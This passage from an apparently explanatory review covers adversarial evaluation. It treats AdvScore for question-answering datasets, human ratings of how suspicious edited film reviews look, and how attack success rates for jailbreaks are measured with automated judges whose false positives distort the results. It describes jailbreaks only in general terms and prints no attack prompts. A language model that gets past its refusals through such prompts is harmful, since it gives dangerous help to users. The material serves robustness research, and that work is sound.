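| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

The researchers also calculated the scores year by year, adding models as they came out. TrickMe was the most adversarial dataset in 2020, but its score fell sharply over the next four years. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022, so skilled models now do better on them than skilled people. AdvQA's score fell the least and was the highest in 2024.

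The early scores rest on only one model for each year from 2020 to 2022. The 2020 model is a passage-retrieval system called DPR. AdvQA's writers saw DPR's results as they worked, so DPR was in effect a targeted model. Newer models may have trained on the older datasets, so AdvQA's slow decline could partly reflect that it is more recent. The comparison stops at models from 2024, and today's models may have closed the remaining gap.

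AdvScore grades the gap between people and models, but it records each answer only as right or wrong. A model that is certain of its wrong answers scores the same as one that guessed them. Sung and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend separately checking whether models' confidence matches their accuracy.

### How suspicious an edited text looks

An edited text can keep its meaning and still look odd, which matters if, for example, a fake review has to convince human readers. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposed showing people a mix of real and edited texts and asking which ones a computer had altered. A text passes if the share of people who suspect it is below a chosen threshold. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) asked a similar yes-or-no question and found that people suspected 60.33% of edited texts and 21.43% of originals.

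Tonni and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question with a five-point scale, from 1 ("very confident" that a person wrote the text and no computer altered it) to 5 ("very confident" that a computer altered it). They used one-sentence film reviews, each in its original form and in four versions produced by different attack methods. Mechanical Turk workers rated the sentences one at a time and never saw two versions of the same review. The researchers report 3,715 ratings, although the group sizes they give imply 3,645.

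| Text | Mean rating | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 | 17% | 61% |
| Alzantot | 2.23 | 21% | 66% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% | 65% |
| Pruthi | 2.55 | 30% | 76% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% | 75% |

Every attack method raised the mean rating, but all the means stayed below 3 ("uncertain"), on the human side of the scale. The increases were statistically significant for BAE and Pruthi and narrowly missed significance for the other two methods.

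The last two columns show what a yes-or-no measure would have reported. People found 27% of all edited texts suspicious if only ratings of 4 and 5 count, and 71% if every rating above 1 counts. Whether BAE or Pruthi looks worse also depends on the cut-off, because BAE received the most 5s but also slightly more 1s than Pruthi. A yes-or-no measure hides this wider spread.

Raters agreed poorly on individual sentences. For the 315 sentences with three ratings each, Tonni and colleagues calculated an average distance from the median rating of 0.61, on a possible range of 0 to 1.33. All three raters agreed on only 43 of these sentences. Random ratings with the same overall proportions of scores would have averaged about 0.70, so the shared intuition that the researchers see in their result is small. Averages over about 600 sentences of each type are still useful for comparing attack methods,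 but a single rating is weak evidence about a single text.

Automatic measures of similarity between the original and edited text couldn't replace the raters, because the measures' correlations with suspicion ranged only from −0.14 to 0.02. The best model the researchers trained to predict the ratings reached 0.515. The raters were so inconsistent that the noise ceiling for any predictor must be low.

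As with altered photographs, suspecting that a text was altered is different from disagreeing about its label. A reader can be sure that a program rewrote a review and still see that the review is positive.

### Attack success rate and who disagrees with whom

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a violent crime. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past the refusal. The usual measure of how well a model resists is the attack success rate, which Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, define as

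$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{responses to attack prompts that count as harmful}}{\text{all responses evaluated}}$$

A test can produce thousands of responses, so researchers normally use an automated judge, usually another language model, to label each one as harmful or not. They check the judge by comparing its labels with those of human raters on a sample.

That comparison measures how much the judge and the raters disagree about a third system's response, not how far the tested model's responses are from those people would give. If a model refused every request, the judge and the raters might agree perfectly that no response was harmful, but that wouldn't show whether people would also have refused those requests.

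The raters' task also varies. Maple and colleagues note that an attack's success can mean that the model didn't explicitly refuse, that it made a real attempt to respond, or that it fulfilled the harmful aim. The same responses can produce quite different success rates under these definitions.

Maple and colleagues rate responses on two scales from 0 to 2. One measures how far a response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and the other measures how much practical help it gives. For most types of harm, a response counts as a violation if it scores 2 on either scale. Nine people rated the same 40 responses, and their reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 for acceptance and 0.63 for practical help. The verdict can be more reliable than the scales because different ratings can lead to the same verdict. If one person gives a response 2 and 1 and another gives it 1 and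 2, they disagree on both scales but agree that it is a violation. A single person rated the other 819 responses, so disagreement on those can't be measured.

Researchers often reduce a judge's graded score to a yes or no. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, applies a threshold of 0.25 to scores from the StrongREJECT judge, so a response that scores 0.26 counts the same as one that scores 1.

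### Six judges on the same responses

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. JailbreakQR, from *JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025), contains 400 responses, including refusals. JailMeter-Eva, from *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues), contains 330 responses and no refusals, and human labellers marked 73 of the responses as successful attacks. Five of the judges ran on the same language model, so differences among them come mainly from their methods.

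The table gives the results for three of the judges. F1 combines precision (the share of the judge's positive verdicts that match the human labels) with recall (the share of human-labelled successes that the judge also marks as successes).

| Judge | F1, JailbreakQR | F1, JailMeter-Eva | Accuracy, JailMeter-Eva |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 92.5% | 89.3% | 95.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 89.8% | 85.0% | 93.0% |
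| JailbreakBench | 81.2% | 69.6% | 85.5% |

JADES was the most accurate on both sets and had the lowest false-positive rates, wrongly flagging 5.8% of the failed attacks in JailbreakQR and 3.9% in JailMeter-Eva. JADES and StrongREJECT divide the judgement into parts, while JailbreakBench gives one overall verdict. Mu suggests that dividing the judgement helps. The result on JailMeter-Eva is more convincing because the team that built JADES also created JailbreakQR.

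Accuracy makes the weaker judges look better than they are. A judge that called every attack in JailMeter-Eva a failure would be right 77.9% of the time, only 7.6 points below JailbreakBench. Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench flagged 85 responses as successes, 55 of them correctly according to the human labels, and missed 18 real successes. It would have reported a success rate of 25.8%, fairly close to the human figure of 22.1%, because its misses partly cancelled its 30 false alarms. A success rate can therefore be nearly right even when more than a third of the responses counted as successes are failures.

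Mu merged partial and full successes and reported only binary agreement, although the human raters had sorted the attacks in JailbreakQR into failed, partially successful and successful. JADES can also give verdicts at three levels.

### How false positives change a success rate

If the true success rate is $t$, the judge's recall is $R$ and its false-positive rate is $F$, the reported rate is

$$r = R\,t + F\,(1-t)$$

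The next table uses JADES's false-positive rate of 5.8% on JailbreakQR and a recall of 90%, which is close to the recall implied by Mu's other figures. Each row describes 1,000 responses.

| True success rate | Harmful responses found | False positives | Reported rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 57 | 6.6% | 14% |
| 5% | 45 | 55 | 10.0% | 45% |
| 20% | 180 | 46 | 22.6% | 80% |
| 50% | 450 | 29 | 47.9% | 94% |

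False positives distort results most when models are robust, because nearly every response could then be a false positive. A model with a true rate of 5% is five times as vulnerable as one with 1%, but the reported rates differ by a factor of only 1.5. JADES had the lowest false-positive rate of the six judges, so the others would generally shrink the difference more.

Maple and colleagues compare responses to the same requests with and without an attack. Across eight models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. They also found that their judges tended to call safe responses unsafe. If their judges had the error rates in the table, the true shares would be about 6.3% and 15.3%, a gap of 9.0 points, and the share of unsafe responses would rise by a factor of 2.4 instead of 1.7. This calculation assumes that the judges make errors at the same rates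 with and without an attack.

### Judges under changed conditions

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives reason to doubt that assumption. The study tested four judges on four models' responses to unaltered harmful requests and several kinds of attack. People rated 6,642 responses from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and responses rated 3 or higher counted as harmful.

The judges' average accuracy was about 57% on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy varied with the model, the attack and the type of request. Changing the cut-off didn't help much. For one judge and one model, the chance that a harmful response scored higher than a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack. The researchers also found no clear correlation between the judges' scores and the full five-point human ratings, even after averaging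 the scores of several judges.

These results differ sharply from Mu's. The HarmBench classifier reached 88.3% accuracy on JailbreakQR, but only 45% to 58% in the March study on responses to unaltered requests from two of the models. This is partly because people in the March study rated only responses that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. It also left many responses that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged, and the researchers found that other judges tend to get such responses wrong too. The 57% therefore describes the judges' accuracy on difficult cases, not on everything a model might write. The human standards also differed, since a response in the March study could count as harmful even if its information was wrong.

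StrongREJECT's false positives are still a serious concern. Of the responses it flagged, people rated 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only about 22% of the flags in this sample, which wasn't random, were correct. (The paper gives the shares as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, evidently the wrong way round.)

False positives also accumulate when a test draws many responses to each request and counts the attack as successful if the judge flags any of them. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent. With 100 responses per request, a model that never writes anything harmful would still fail on 63% of requests ($1-0.99^{100}$).

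The researchers correct a reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, recommends the same correction and asks researchers to publish the judge's precision and recall on a sample with human labels. In the 5% row of the table, multiplying 10.0% by a precision of 45% gives 4.5%. Dividing that by the recall of 90% accounts for the harmful responses that the judge missed and gives 5%.

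Precision has to be measured on the model and attack under test. Applying the 80% precision from the 20% row to the model with a true rate of 5% would give an estimate of 8%, even though the judge's recall and false-positive rate are the same in both rows. In practice, those rates can also change. An evaluator therefore needs new human labels for each combination of model and attack, including labels for some responses that the judge marked harmless, because the flagged responses don't include the harmful ones it missed.
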